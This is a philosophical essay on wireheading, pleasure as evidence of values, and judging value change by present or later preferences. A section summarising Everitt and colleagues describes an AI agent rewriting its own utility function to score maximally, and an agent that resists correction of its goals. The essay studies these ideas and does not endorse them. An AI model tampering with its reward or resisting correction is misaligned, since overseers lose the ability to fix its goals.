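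Even if Byrnes is entirely right, endorsement isn't another pleasure. In his example, someone who feels cold goes upstairs for a sweater because the thought of getting it has positive valence, even though climbing the stairs isn't enjoyable. Ruth could likewise endorse giving up cigarettes and be miserable for a month while she does it. So a surgeon who offers her pleasure isn't offering her more of whatever her endorsement consists of.

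### Values as what people say they are

Byrnes's model also explains why values, which he prefers to define as whatever people say their values are, may have very little influence on behaviour. Saying "I'm going to quit" is an action, so Ruth says it if the thought of saying it has positive valence. While she speaks, she is thinking about how she will come across, and the attractive picture of herself as a non-smoker gets most of the weight. The taste of the next cigarette gets little, because it is in the future and isn't what the conversation is about. After dinner the weights are reversed, though she can be completely sincere both times.

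Byrnes thinks that such values still have effects. Someone who values being a good friend may be a bad one, but they will then feel bad about it, deny it, avoid thinking about it or make excuses. If they did none of these things, he would conclude that they didn't value being a good friend and had been lying or confused. Watson set a higher standard. He thought that if an alleged value never inclined a person to act on it, in suitable circumstances, the person didn't hold it. If Ruth has made excuses for her smoking for twenty years but never hesitated over a cigarette, Byrnes would say that she values quitting, and Watson would doubt it.

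This definition doesn't help the argument for the surgery. If Ruth's values are what she says they are, they don't include everything her brain responds to with "yay", because it responds that way to cigarettes, which she leaves out.

### Approval as a drive

Byrnes later gives a less flattering account of where endorsement comes from. *Social drives 2* (2025) describes a drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire feel good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. Just imagining their reaction can produce a faint version of the feeling.

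When people think about themselves as if from the outside, they tend to think about how they look to others. So Byrnes expects them to regard a desire as truly their own if their friends admire it, and as an alien urge if their friends don't. He imagines wanting both to read in bed and to walk alone outdoors. If his friends loved the outdoors, he would blame a skipped walk on his addiction to a silly book, but if they were bookish, he would say restlessness had kept him from reading. He thinks this division between desires also predicts what people use willpower for, and how they would change themselves with drugs or therapy if they could.

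Byrnes suspects that many people think about how others see them thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He used to find this puzzling, but now thinks he is imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it.

If he is right, Ruth might have embraced her craving and dismissed her worries about her lungs as timid if her friends had all found smoking glamorous. In the same way, some people may refuse the surgeon's operation because they have absorbed their friends' contempt for wireheads and mistaken it for their own judgment.

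This is a reason to distrust endorsement sometimes, but the evidence for it is limited. Byrnes says that social approval has a disproportionate influence on which desires people identify with, though he allows for other influences. The brain circuit he proposes is hypothetical, and as far as he knows, nobody has identified some of the neurons it requires. In a note added in May 2026, he connects the theory with reports that some sociopaths, who on his account feel little Approval Reward, also lack a strong sense of self. The reports fit the theory, but something else about sociopathy could explain the weak sense of self.

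Approval could also cause an endorsement without being its object, just as Moore thought pleasure could cause a desire for port. Ruth might have started to care about her lungs because her friends admired healthy people, and now care about them for their own sake. She can test this by asking whether she would still want to stop if nobody ever found out that she smoked. The test is imperfect, because Byrnes expects the habit of seeking approval to have some effect even when people are sure nobody will know. But if she also imagines friends who admire smokers, and still wants to stop, approval is probably not all she cares about.

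### Whether this rescues the surgeon's argument

Even if endorsement consists entirely of affect, the usual reply to the surgeon requires only that affects can have different objects. Ruth has separate feelings about the taste of smoke, her lungs, her craving, and the surgeon's offer, and these are distinct because of what they are about, even if they are all the same kind of state.

The surgeon mistakenly counts imagined "yays" as real ones. Byrnes distinguishes between real and imagined valence. Ruth can picture herself thrilled by a parking fine without being thrilled, just as you can picture a purple tree outside the window without seeing one. The thrill she pictures is an imagined valence and only part of the thought, while the real valence is her brain's present response to the whole thought.

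Endorsement and positive feeling aren't completely separate. Byrnes notes that imagining yourself furious makes you slightly angry, and imagining enormous delight presumably makes the rewiring slightly more attractive. So we should expect almost everyone to feel some pull towards it, though the pull may be far too weak to decide the matter for someone who cares about other things.

If we accept this reply, someone who turns the surgeon down can no longer say that her reason has overruled her feelings, because her refusal also consists of feelings. Watson's objection to Frankfurt then applies to her, since her feeling about the operation seems to be just one more competing feeling.

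Ruth can still defend siding with her wish to stop because it is based on more considerations. Her craving is a response to little more than the next few minutes, whereas she still wants to stop after thinking about her lungs, her grandchildren and the evenings when she will miss smoking. Byrnes himself thinks that people's assessments are more likely to stand up to scrutiny and hindsight when they have the specifics in mind. Ruth can question her wish to stop as well, but she would have to rely on some of her other values to do so, since, as Watson pointed out, nobody can step back from all of their values at once.

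This gives endorsement less authority than Watson's judgement of worth had. What a person endorses can depend on accidents, such as which thought came first. Byrnes points out that once people start to like a way of thinking, it affects all their later deliberation, so the same person might have reached a different conclusion, or might never settle on one. He also thinks that people's innate drives differ in strength, so two people could reflect equally carefully on the surgeon's offer and reach opposite conclusions. If one of them accepts after considering everything she cares about, the reply gives no grounds for calling her confused.

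The surgeon still can't argue that because Ruth's values consist of affect, she should want as much affect as possible. Byrnes compares valence to atoms, which make up bacteria but don't fully explain them. A biologist who wants to grow a particular bacterium needs the right atoms in the right arrangement, not as many atoms as possible.

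## Pleasure as evidence of what a person values

Suppose a friend persuades Ruth to try a choir on one of the evenings when she would otherwise smoke. She expects to be bored, but she comes home elated and decides that singing matters to her more than she had realised. She seems to have learned something about herself from her elation. If pleasure is evidence in this way, it can be important without being the thing she values, just as fingerprints are important to a detective who would gain nothing by adding more of them.

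In this section, a "yay" is an enjoyable reward signal such as Ruth's elation, and a "boo" is an unpleasant one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that people treat reward signals as evidence of what they value. They start by noting that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they chased a goal for years and now think they were following a social script. Someone who says this is admitting a mistaken belief about their own values, which is different from a change in their urges. A rat, for example, can come to press a lever more often without any beliefs about what it values.

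Facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should want, so it is unclear what could count as evidence about values. Wentworth and Lorell answer that reward counts. When something feels good, people raise their estimate of how much they value it, much as they raise their estimate of the chance of rain when they see clouds. Their title refers to a bridge from "is" to "ought", but the proposal doesn't supply one, because when Ruth learns that she values singing, she is still learning a fact about herself.

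### What Ruth can learn from a "yay"

Suppose Ruth starts with a probability of 0.5 that she values singing. If she does, an evening with the choir has a 0.9 chance of producing a "yay". If she doesn't, the chance is 0.2, since the company might cheer her up. She goes, and gets a "yay". The chance that she values singing and gets a "yay" was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that she doesn't value it and gets one anyway was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Her new probability should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If she had felt nothing, it should have fallen to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

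Suppose she sings with a stimulator in her brain that produces a "yay" whatever she does. The chance of a "yay" is then 1 whether or not she values singing, so her probability that she values it stays at 0.5. However intense a forced "yay" is, she can't learn from it whether she values singing. Wine at rehearsal is an intermediate case if it would cheer her up half the time regardless of the music.

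| Evening | Chance of a "yay" if she values singing | Chance of a "yay" if she doesn't | Her probability after a "yay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| With wine | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| With the stimulator | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ruth has to know about the stimulator to draw the right conclusion. If someone had implanted it in secret, she would move to 0.82 and be misled.

Ruth has a 0.55 chance of a "yay" on an ordinary evening, and the stimulator makes one certain. She should switch it on if "yays" are what she wants. But if she wants to spend her evenings on things she values, the stimulator doesn't help, and it takes away evidence she could have used to decide whether to go back. On an ordinary evening, a "yay" would have raised her probability that she values the activity to 0.82, and the absence of one would have lowered it to 0.11. The surgeon's patient would lose this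 kind of evidence permanently.

In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell credit an idealised mathematical version of the proposal to Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, who designed it mainly to stop an artificial agent from wireheading. An agent that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable has nothing to gain by faking it. Wentworth and Lorell think that people can avoid wireheading for the same reason. That may be true of people who would refuse permanent bliss, but anyone who would immediately accept it is apparently not treating "yays" as evidence of what is valuable.

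A hedonist will point out that the calculation is only about singing. Ruth might also wonder whether she values feeling elated, whatever the cause. The stimulator would be a good way to find out if it produced pleasure and left her other reactions alone. The Tübingen patient knew what 4 volts felt like and could still say how much happiness he wanted. But the surgeon's device produces a "yay" to everything, including the thought of bliss, so it would force Ruth to approve of bliss too.

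### A dish of ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a person who tries escamoles, enjoys the first mouthful, and rates the dish highly. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae. The eater pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers the rating. Later, the eater reasons that an automatic aversion to putting insects in one's mouth would produce this disgust whatever the eater valued. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, so the eater partly restores the rating. Wentworth and Lorell call this "explaining away" the signal.

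Suppose the eater starts with a 0.2 probability that their values count against the dish and, independently, a 0.5 probability that they have the aversion. The chances of disgust below are invented.

| What counts against the dish | Probability beforehand | Chance of disgust | Probability of this case and disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and aversion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Values only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
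| Aversion only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The disgust raises the probability that the eater's values count against the dish from 0.2 to 0.15 / 0.39, or about 0.38. Once the eater is sure they have the aversion, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability falls to 0.09 / 0.33, or about 0.27.

Carruthers describes a similar reaction. Someone who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If they later learn that a virus caused the vomiting, they can explain the disgust away, though they may still feel it.

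Ordinary facts can also change people's beliefs about their values. When an eater who already values health hears from someone else that escamoles are healthy, the eater rates them more highly without feeling anything.

Treating feelings as evidence also helps with a counterexample to Wentworth's later claim, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, that "yumminess" measures a person's values. One reader firmly valued helping sick friends, but found the thought of buying and delivering their groceries merely annoying. If yumminess is only one piece of evidence, the reader can attribute the annoyance to the errand and still believe that they value helping. In the same discussion, Wentworth says that values are, loosely, the things in the world that trigger the feelings and "definitely not the feelings themselves". He would think about future ways of rewriting his own values much as he thinks about heroin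 now.

A more awkward problem is that beliefs about something's value can change how much pleasure it gives. Carruthers cites research in which people enjoyed a wine more because they expected it to taste good. If Ruth joins the choir convinced that she will love it, that belief may produce some of the pleasure she then counts as confirmation. She should give that pleasure less weight, because it is not independent of the belief it seems to confirm.

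### Is pleasure a perception or a command?

If pleasure represents evolutionary value, as Carruthers thinks, it is rather like perception. In his example from *Human Motives* (2024), the pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry makes eating more seem worthwhile. Like a perception, this impression can be mistaken. On this view, the stimulator would cause something like a hallucination of goodness.

Carruthers uses the theory to answer a new form of psychological hedonism. Its defenders observe that people weigh everything by pleasure and displeasure, as when they decide whether honey is worth the bee stings. They infer that someone who saves a life does it for the good feeling. Carruthers accepts the observation but rejects the inference. In his view, when someone anticipates a rescue with pleasure, that pleasure is the impression that the rescue is worth doing. The rescuer acts on this impression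 but not in order to have it, just as Moore's drinker is moved by a pleasant thought but wants the port.

His theory only partly supports Wentworth and Lorell, however. The pleasure of sugar may correctly represent something that helped our ancestors survive, but a person may not care about that. If pleasure tracks fitness, it is good evidence of what someone values only where their values and fitness overlap.

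In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) defend the rival view that pleasure is the command "More of me!" On their view, when a man scalds his hand, one part of his pain represents the burning and another commands "Less of me!" They think the two parts can separate, because people with pain asymbolia report pains that don't feel unpleasant.

Even if every pleasure commands a person to get more of it, a brain can still approve of friends without also approving of its own approval, as the usual reply to the surgeon holds. This is because a person can receive a command without endorsing it. Barlassina and Hayward describe a celibate ascetic who becomes sexually aroused against his will. The arousal may be thoroughly pleasant, so on their theory it commands him to get more of it, but he wants it to end. The command is part of the pleasure and arises whether or not he agrees.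 To endorse it, he would have to respond to it with approval, but he rejects it.

On Barlassina and Hayward's preferred account, someone who properly takes in a command becomes motivated to obey it, so the ascetic feels a pull to obey and doesn't just notice the command. But other motives can be stronger, as when a marathon runner endures pain because she wants even more to finish.

On this theory, a pleasure commands only more of the same type of experience. A stimulator could supply that without limit, so someone who obeyed no other commands would accept the surgeon's operation. But people have other motives too. In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), Barlassina describes a decision-making system that tries to satisfy as many commands as it can. An unpleasant thirst involves two commands, "Drink water!" and "Less of me!", and a glass of water satisfies both. An electrode that removed only the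 unpleasantness would leave the first unsatisfied. Likewise, an electrode could prolong someone's pleasure at a friend's recovery, but it couldn't satisfy their desire that the friend recover.

Carruthers objects that if valence lies behind all decisions and consists of commands about experience, then people decide everything for the sake of their own experiences. Barlassina can deny that valence lies behind all decisions, since he thinks most motives to act on the world don't come from pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The objection is stronger against his account of decisions that rely on imagination, in which people imagine having various experiences and compare how pleasant they are. To explain why someone would die for a revolution, he cites studies of people who feel at one with their group and so, he argues, can imagine enjoying its victory after their own death. This explanation would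 be strained for the dying parent, who seems to need only to imagine the daughter safely ashore.

Neither theory easily explains some ordinary behaviour. Carruthers points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, although "Less of me!" should make them look away. Barlassina points out that people who have eaten a hot pepper gulp down milk even though they know their mouths are undamaged, which is odd if the unpleasantness only represents damage. Carruthers could compare the unpleasantness to a visual illusion, which persists after people recognise it, but people seldom act on an illusion they have recognised.

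On either theory, Ruth can treat a "yay" as evidence. A perception is evidence, and a command can be too. A soldier who hears a reliable sergeant shout "Get down!" has good reason to believe there is danger. He would learn nothing from a recording of the shout that played all day.

### Values in the questions a person asks

Some of a person's values may not produce any reward signal. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues for this using reinforcement learning, a family of models in which an agent learns from reward how to act. Such an agent needs expectations of reward, like the rat's in the juice example, and also a way to divide the world into situations and options. Aronowitz argues that people's values lie partly in these divisions.

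Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha sees no significance in separating meat from dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and in a sense still values part of her old life.

One could reply that the division merely reflects values that Masha has or used to have. Aronowitz accepts this for a simple machine in a hedge maze. A machine that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that looks for the exit needs only a floor plan. An engineer who knows the goal, the maze and the machine's limits can work out the best way to represent the maze, so the representation isn't a separate source of value.

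How people divide what they see into events also depends on habit, upbringing and language. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of motion changed, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Nobody could predict such divisions just from what people currently find rewarding.

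This shows that the divisions are partly independent of reward, but that alone doesn't make them values. Masha's question may be only a habit. Aronowitz also discusses what people should do when their divisions conflict with their stated values. For example, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds, but when he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and never considers visible coatings, which he knows protect birds much better. On the usual view, he values birds and plans badly. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, and thinks he could become consistent by changing either his planning or his stated values.

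Zaid is the reverse case. He doesn't care about birds, but after spending a lot of time with his bird-loving brother, he has picked up the habit of planning around birds. Aronowitz thinks this habit gives him some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive. A more cautious view is that the habit gives him a chance to discover whether he cares, because he now notices things that might produce a "yay" or a "boo".

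Even on the cautious view, reward is an incomplete guide to what Ruth values, because she can't get a "yay" from an option that never occurs to her. The surgeon's patient might also keep asking, out of habit, whether people have enough to eat, even though every answer now feels equally good.

### Which signals count as errors?

Ruth can learn from her feelings only if she can tell a reliable signal from a faulty one, and it isn't obvious what makes a signal faulty. Suppose she catches flu and singing feels pointless for a week. She could say that the illness distorted the signal, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both descriptions fit everything she feels, so she couldn't use any further "yay" or "boo" to choose between them. The stimulator raises the same problem. Ruth dismissed its "yays" as forced, but someone else might accept them as showing what they now value.

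Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are real in the way Harry Potter is real. Nobody can meet him, but readers can be right or wrong about him, because the books describe him consistently enough to support predictions. Similarly, on their view, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values would explain that person's reward signals. They accept that the signals might not fit any consistent set of values, in which case people's beliefs about their values would not be about anything.

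They explain how to classify changes using the example of a strange computer-generated object on a television screen. If the object gradually turns into a different one, the object has changed. If a viewer notices a patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. If half the screen goes blue, the viewer blames the television, because televisions often break that way.

Wentworth and Lorell treat ageing and pregnancy as real changes in values, because both alter a person's reward signals over a long period. By contrast, someone who wanted power but finds they are too squeamish to trample on others for it has discovered something that was already true of them. A drug rush is like the blue screen, because people know that drugs interfere with reward.

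This works well for short disturbances with a familiar cause. It is simpler to suppose that flu dulled Ruth's pleasure than that her love of singing vanished on Monday and returned on Friday. But one reader of the essay objected that some people call a drug awesome rather than saying it has hacked their reward system. In this reader's view, which description they choose depends on whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. If so, calling the signal "hacked" already expresses a judgement about it.

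Upbringing is even harder to classify, because it can shape what feels good without anything malfunctioning the way a broken television does. Another reader imagined a child who learns from hard-working friends to feel good about dutiful work, but who might have learned from different parents to feel good about solving puzzles.

The surgeon's operation is an even harder case because it is permanent. After ten years of constant "yays", "this person values everything equally" and "this signal is stuck" both fit the signal perfectly. If the television were showing a real tree, a viewer could go outside and look at it, but with values there is no further object to check. The two descriptions disagree about whether the patient values a friend's recovery more than a parking fine. That is a much larger uncertainty than the kind a defender might call normal, such as the tiny uncertainty about temperature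 that remains in a statistical model of a gas even after someone has measured every particle.

Readers may disagree about whether fan fiction shows what Harry Potter is really like. They can't settle this by reading the stories more closely, because they first have to decide which stories count. Ruth likewise has to decide which of her signals count, and she can decide only by what she already believes and endorses. Before an operation, she has good reason to exclude "yays" that she knows a device would produce no matter what happened, so the surgeon can't cite them as proof that she would value her new life. Afterwards she might decide to count them, and nothing in the signals would show that she was wrong.

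## Whether to judge the change by present values or later ones

Patients who decide after the operation to count the device's "yays" will probably be grateful they had it, so the surgeon can tell anyone who hesitates, "You'll be glad you did it." In this section, a "yay" is endorsement, and the operation changes what the patient endorses. We can judge the operation by the values the patient holds beforehand (the present standard) or by those the patient will hold afterwards (the later standard).

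Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, takes being glad of something to mean preferring it to what would have happened otherwise. The surgeon's original offer wouldn't make anyone glad in that sense, since a patient who approves equally of everything prefers nothing. But suppose the device instead left the patient caring only about pleasure. That patient would be glad to have left their old life, so the surgeon's promise would be true.

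### Learning what bliss feels like

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested that people who refuse to wirehead may be wrong about their own preferences, because they have never felt what they are refusing. Someone who has never known much pain might agree to a year of torture in exchange for an extra year of ordinary life, and would soon regret it. Someone who has never known extreme bliss might undervalue it. Dai imagined a benevolent AI working out what each person would prefer if they knew what wireheading felt like.

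In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Kaj Sotala (2010) first took Dai to mean that our wireheaded selves would approve of being wireheaded, then added a correction. The two claims are easy to confuse, but Sotala's best argument works only against the first. He imagines "anti-wireheading", an operation that leaves someone in excruciating pain and determined to get the pain back if it ever stopped. Nobody would conclude that this person had been wrong to fear the operation, so later approval is not enough to justify a change. A hedonist can answer that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that justifies wireheading by the pleasure it produces rather than by the patient's later approval.

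Sotala goes further and says that people can be mistaken about whether they will like something, but never about whether they want it. If someone doesn't want a thing, tries it and then wants it, the experience has changed them. One reader objected by describing a man who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, and eats it all the time from then on. He seems to have been wrong about sushi. The reader contrasted him with a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it distresses him. The vegetarian seems to have been right to refuse.

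Another reader explained the difference by what each person expected. The man who avoided sushi wrongly expected it to taste disgusting. People who refuse to wirehead already expect to enjoy it immensely, so enjoying it wouldn't correct any mistake. Nor would enjoying beef correct a mistake by the vegetarian, if taste was never his reason for avoiding it. This explanation seems right, but Dai could reply that "immensely" is vague, and that people may still be underestimating how good bliss is.

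Dai gave the example of choosing between red and blue ice cream without knowing how either tastes. You choose the red one because you like red, but then a reliable adviser tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew both flavours. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because the advice would help him satisfy a preference he already had. But if he wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the advice would make no difference. Similarly, someone may want the best life that doesn't depend on an electrode, and learning more about the electrode wouldn't change that.

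Dai also listed ways people's wants can change. Changes seemed acceptable if they came from new evidence, from working out what one's beliefs imply, or from correcting an error in reasoning, but not if they came from new errors or brain damage. Whether a deliberate change to the brain was acceptable depended on the case. Dai's suggestion about bliss concerns new evidence, whereas the surgeon is offering a deliberate change to the brain.

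In principle, a trial could provide the evidence without a permanent change. The surgeon would run the device for a day, then restore the patient's brain exactly, except for the memory of that day. If the patient asked to have the device back, Dai would have a good case. Sotala doubts that a memory would be enough, because remembering bliss doesn't bring it back, and patients would only have what they already knew, stored in another form. That seems too pessimistic, since people who remember a bad toothache often take more care to avoid another one. But the trial would have to leave no craving. Portenoy's patient knew what her stimulator felt like, but her demands to have it back are poor evidence of what she would have chosen if she hadn't craved it.

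### Two ways to score a future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formally model the choice between present and later standards. Their agent acts in a series of steps. It has a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1 based on what has happened so far, and it can replace that function at any step. It tries to maximise the total score, but each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

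What the agent does depends on which utility function it uses to score its future:

- **Later standard:** it scores each step with the function it will have after that step's change.
- **Present standard:** it scores every step with the function it has now, while taking into account that a changed self would act differently.

Everitt and colleagues call the first agent "hedonistic" and the second "realistic", although the definition of the hedonistic agent doesn't mention pleasure. They prove that this agent can do no better than to adopt a function that gives every possible history a score of 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10.

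Their example is an agent that scores points by winning at chess. It discovers that typing a command instead of a move would give it a utility function that always returns 1. Suppose it would average 0.6 a step without the change, for a total of 6, and would never win again after the change. By the later standard, the change is worth 10 and ordinary chess is worth 6, so the agent types the command. By the present standard, the change is worth 0, so the agent keeps playing chess.

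A third kind of agent, which the paper calls "ignorant", also uses its present function, but it doesn't foresee that it would act differently after a change. It is therefore indifferent to changing and may do so by accident. A person who tries an addictive drug, confident that their priorities will stay the same, makes a similar mistake.

Everitt and colleagues measure success by the agent's original function, and they admit that the realistic agent's success by that measure is almost true by definition. Their proofs therefore don't establish that a rational person should use the present standard. But the model shows that an agent can correctly predict that it would approve of a change and decline to make it without being inconsistent. It also shows that, oddly, an agent using the later standard has the same reason to make the change whether it began by caring about chess, famine relief or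 its friends.

### Who could endorse the operation

Suppose Ruth scores two possible lives for pleasure and for projects, which here include her friendships and her work. Her ordinary life has pleasure 50 and projects 80, and the altered life has pleasure 100 and projects 0. If she gives pleasure a weight of *w* and projects a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- Ordinary life: 50*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 30*w*
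- Altered life: 100*w*

The altered life scores higher only if 100*w* is greater than 80 − 30*w*, so *w* must be above 80/130, or about 0.62.

| Weight on pleasure beforehand | Ordinary life | Altered life | Choice by the present standard | Attitude after the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72.5 | 25 | Refuse | Glad |
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 | Refuse | Glad |
| 0.8 | 56 | 80 | Accept | Glad |

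After the operation the weight on pleasure is 1, so every patient scores the altered life at 100 and the old one at 50. Because they are all equally glad, Ruth can't learn from their gladness whether she is more like the first patient or the third. If her weight is 0.5, she can refuse while fully believing that she would have been glad. Someone with a weight of 0.8 can accept without confusion, and doesn't need the prospect of later gladness as a reason.

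Dai's suggestion changes the score given to the bliss, while the surgeon changes the weight. Suppose Ruth learns that the bliss deserves a score of 200. She should then accept if *w* is above 80/230, or about 0.35, so with a weight of 0.5 she should change her mind. Her values are the same as before, but she has learned something about the altered life. If the bliss deserved a score of 1,000, anyone with a weight above about 0.08 should accept, unless extra pleasure matters less to them the more they have, or there are projects they would not trade for any amount of it.

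A gentler operation would be much easier to endorse. If it raised Ruth's pleasure from 50 to 60 without changing her projects or her weights, she would have reason to accept it as long as she gave pleasure any weight above zero.

Any compromise that counts both standards needs some way to compare the strength of preferences before and after the change, and the preferences themselves don't supply one. With a weight of 0.5, Ruth loses 15 points by the present standard and gains 50 by the later one, for a total gain of 35. But the two sets of points needn't be in the same units. If we divide all the later scores by 100, the altered Ruth still ranks the two lives in the same order, but her gain shrinks to 0.5 and the total becomes a loss of 14.5. One of Sotala's readers raised this difficulty against a proposal to judge by both standards and follow the more pessimistic one.

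### When later gladness is evidence

People often rely on how they will feel afterwards when they make a decision. Harman describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, so she decided to work. She thinks this was good reasoning, because the benefit to the paper explained both why she should work and why she would be glad. Her gladness was a sign that working was the better choice, not the reason it was better.

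In other cases the sign is misleading. Harman imagines a drug that distorts someone's view of the world, so that they make terrible choices and are delighted with them. Their gladness would be unreasonable, so we can easily discount it. Her other case is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and will reasonably be glad that she didn't wait. Harman still thinks she should wait. If she does, she will probably have a different child later and be glad of that one. Loving a particular child can make it reasonable to prefer having had that child, even if the preference wasn't reasonable before the child existed.

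Harman therefore treats later gladness as evidence, which other facts can undermine. For example, the gladness may come from attachment to a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The second explanation seems to apply to the surgeon's patient, who can no longer see the appeal of caring about friends.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) thinks that these exceptions rule out too much. Piano lessons may also shape who a child becomes, and parents sensibly ask whether the child will be glad of them. Howard proposes comparing the attitudes that would follow from every option. Her example is an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he should also have suspected that his son might be making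 the best of the few options he had left. A son with unbroken legs would be glad too, and his gladness would not raise this suspicion, so the father should have left his legs alone.

We can apply Howard's comparison to the surgeon's offer. If Ruth refuses, she will probably be glad of her friends and her singing, provided they go reasonably well. If she accepts, she will be glad because the device makes her glad. That favours refusing, though less strongly for someone who expected to be miserable without the operation.

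John Rawls objected to a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock treatment to change her philosophical beliefs and points out that she will approve of it later. If the psychiatrist says she will approve because he treated her, he has given a cause but not a justification. Howard thinks Rawls was right to be suspicious but dismissed later approval too quickly. All values have causes, and the patient might come to hold her new beliefs for reasons she could defend without mentioning the treatment. The surgeon's patient can offer one such reason, that the bliss feels wonderful, but Ruth already knew that when she refused.

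### Asking those who have tried both

John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who knows both would choose, but he wanted judges who could still appreciate both. He thought that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first. The surgeon might offer former patients as judges because they have lived both lives and prefer the second, but the operation has removed their capacity for the higher pleasures.

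Ruth isn't a competent judge either, because she has never felt the bliss. The patient in Tübingen, who tried intense happiness but asked to be only a little happier, comes closer to being one. But he was one anxious man in a hospital, and Mill wanted the judgment of almost everyone with the relevant experience.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way nothing else could and also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry gives the example of falling in love for the first time. The surgeon's operation would be transformative in both ways. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) distinguish two problems for someone deciding whether to have such an experience: they can't predict well how valuable it will be to them, and it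 is unclear whether they should decide only by their present preferences. Sebo and Paul observe that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have, a preference they couldn't have had earlier.

More information can help with the first problem. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine what motherhood is like can still decide rationally by relying on what other people say about its value. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their own children exist and may take this as proof that having children was the better choice. Contented wireheads would be much worse witnesses, because every one of the surgeon's patients would recommend the operation, while parents sometimes say that having children was a mistake.

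No testimony could solve the second problem. Even if Ruth had a perfect description of the bliss and of everything she would think afterwards, she would still have to decide whether the preferences she would acquire should count. Paul has suggested that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That helps someone who is curious about parenthood, but the surgeon has already told Ruth that she would become someone who cares only about pleasure.

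### Preferences about a whole life

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case in which adding up satisfied desires gives the wrong answer. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug that feels neither good nor bad. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour, but you have a lifetime's supply, so you always can. You regret being addicted, though less strongly than you want each injection.

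Suppose we give each morning's desire a strength of 10. Over fifty years, the injections satisfy 182,500 points of desire. Even if we subtract 1,000 points for your regret, a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that Parfit has done you an enormous favour, though hardly anyone would thank him for it.

He suggested looking instead at global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would rather live without the addiction than with it and a reliable supply. On this view, Ruth needn't be impressed by the number of "yays" the surgeon can produce, because what matters is which life she prefers overall.

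However, the surgeon can change global preferences too. Parfit's addict goes on regretting the addiction, but the surgeon's patient, asked to compare two whole lives, would prefer the altered one. Appealing to second-order desires doesn't help, because the operation changes those as well. If the operation changes everything the patient could use to judge it, the patient will find no fault with it afterwards. A decision based on global preferences therefore still has to specify whether to use those held before the operation or after it.

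### What separates growth from replacement

Judging a change by present values can be too strict. A six-year-old who judged every change by six-year-old values would have little reason to want to grow up. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic agent will resist having its utility function corrected, even if the original function was a mistake. If its function is supposed to improve as it learns, it will want to stop learning.

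Most adults are not so rigid, because their values include some openness to change. A student starting a history degree can sincerely say, "If I find out that the past matters more than I think, I want to care about it more." The student's present values support getting an education before anyone knows what it will lead to, but they don't commit the student to caring about whatever someone implants. Similarly, Ruth could join a choir in the hope of coming to love music, yet refuse a drug that would make her love the first thing she heard.

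This doesn't cover everyone. A severely depressed person may see no point in getting better, and one of Sotala's readers compared people who refuse to wirehead with such a patient. On this view, an adviser who knew better would be right to change both of them. But recovery usually lets the patient care again about things they used to care about, and often about things they still wish they could care about. They can also still be disappointed. They may enjoy a friend's visit again but hate a parking fine, or decide that the treatment's side effects weren't worth it. Because they could have concluded that the treatment was a mistake, their gladness is some evidence that it was worthwhile, unlike the gladness of the surgeon's patient.

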